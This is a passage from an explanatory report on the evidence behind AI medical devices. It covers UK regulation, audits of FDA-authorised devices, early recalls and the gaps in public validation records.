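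### Britain's approach

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, still mainly applies rules based on older European law. Under these rules, much diagnostic software falls into the lowest risk class, and its maker can declare that it complies without an outside check. The agency has said it plans to move such software into higher classes. It also accepts many devices certified under the EU's stricter rules, so how closely a British hospital's software was checked can depend on which route its maker chose.

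Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices in use and report problems. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies, hospitals and regulators work through difficult products together before the rules are settled. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on what to buy, can recommend that hospitals use a promising product while they collect the missing evidence. The FDA is considering a similar exchange, although under a NICE recommendation hospitals at least have to say what evidence they will gather.

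### What audits of authorised devices found

Researchers have repeatedly searched public records for the evidence behind FDA-authorised devices. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, read the agency's published summary of each device. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, looked for published clinical tests. A review in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026 looked for registered prospective trials.

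| Audit | Devices | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130 | 126 tested only on past data; 93 with no public report of testing at more than one site |
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | 226 with no published clinical validation; 22 with a randomised trial |
| *PLOS Digital Health* review | 1,357 | 34 linked to registered prospective trials; 3 assessed on patient-centred outcomes |

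In the newest audit, only 2.5% of devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and about one in 450 had been assessed on an outcome that matters directly to patients. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has noted that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in practice.

The older audit by Wu and colleagues is more informative about generalisation, because it counted sites and patients. For 59 of the 130 devices, the public summary did not give the number of patients in the test. Among the rest, the median was 300. If 10% of those 300 patients had the condition, sensitivity would be estimated from 30 people. Only 17 summaries mentioned results for different demographic groups. The summaries predate the January 2025 draft guidance, so newer ones may be better.

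European records are harder to audit because makers have to publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed evidence of effectiveness for 100 products on sale in Europe and found none for 64 of them.

### Early recalls

If weak testing lets faulty devices through, some of the faults should appear soon after sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of these recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

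The timing of the recalls is more worrying, because a fault that appears within a year may well have been present during review. The link between recalls and missing validation is harder to interpret. Most authorised devices have little public validation, so most recalled devices would lack it even if validation made no difference. For example, if 80 of 100 devices had no reported validation and recalls were random, about 80% of recalled devices would also have none.

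Large companies complicate the comparison further. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may rush products to market, but their products probably also have more users, who find more faults. A recall often means only that the company sends out a software correction while hospitals keep using the device.

A device without recalls may have serious faults that nobody has noticed. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but they can report only those they learn of. A doctor who finds a tumour two years after a model missed it may not know that the hospital used a model, and may see the miss as an ordinary error of judgement. Poor performance in one group of patients is even harder to spot, because no single case reveals it.

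### What a missing public record proves

When the public record has gaps, outsiders can't check how well a device works, but the company may still have tested it. Companies send the FDA much more than the agency publishes, and a 510(k) summary can leave out the number of sites or the results for each patient group even if reviewers saw them. Companies also don't have to register a study that uses only stored images.

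The result of an audit therefore depends on where the researchers look. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues counted 148 of 521 devices (28%) as prospectively validated, more than ten times the share that the 2026 review linked to registered prospective trials. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions, since a study can be prospective without being a registered trial. Researchers can also miss a trial registered abroad or under an earlier name for the software, and devices authorised since 2024 may have less evidence.

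Registered trials can also make the evidence for a device look stronger than it is. A trial may be unfinished, may have tested an older version or, like the TRICORDER stethoscope trial, may have found no clear benefit.

Many of the 1,357 devices only sharpen an image or measure an organ, and a trial of survival would be a poor way to test them. A more useful figure would be the share with good evidence among devices that influence who gets treated, but none of the totals above provides it. That share could still be very low. Only three devices were assessed on patient-centred outcomes, so it would reach 10% only if no more than 30 of the 1,357 influenced treatment, which is implausible.

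Better public summaries would settle many of these doubts with little extra work. The FDA's January 2025 draft includes an example of a model card, a short standard description of a model and its test results, for companies to add to their public summaries. Until such cards are common, a hospital has to ask the manufacturer for results by site, scanner and patient group before it buys. A company that has these results should be able to share them easily under a confidentiality agreement.
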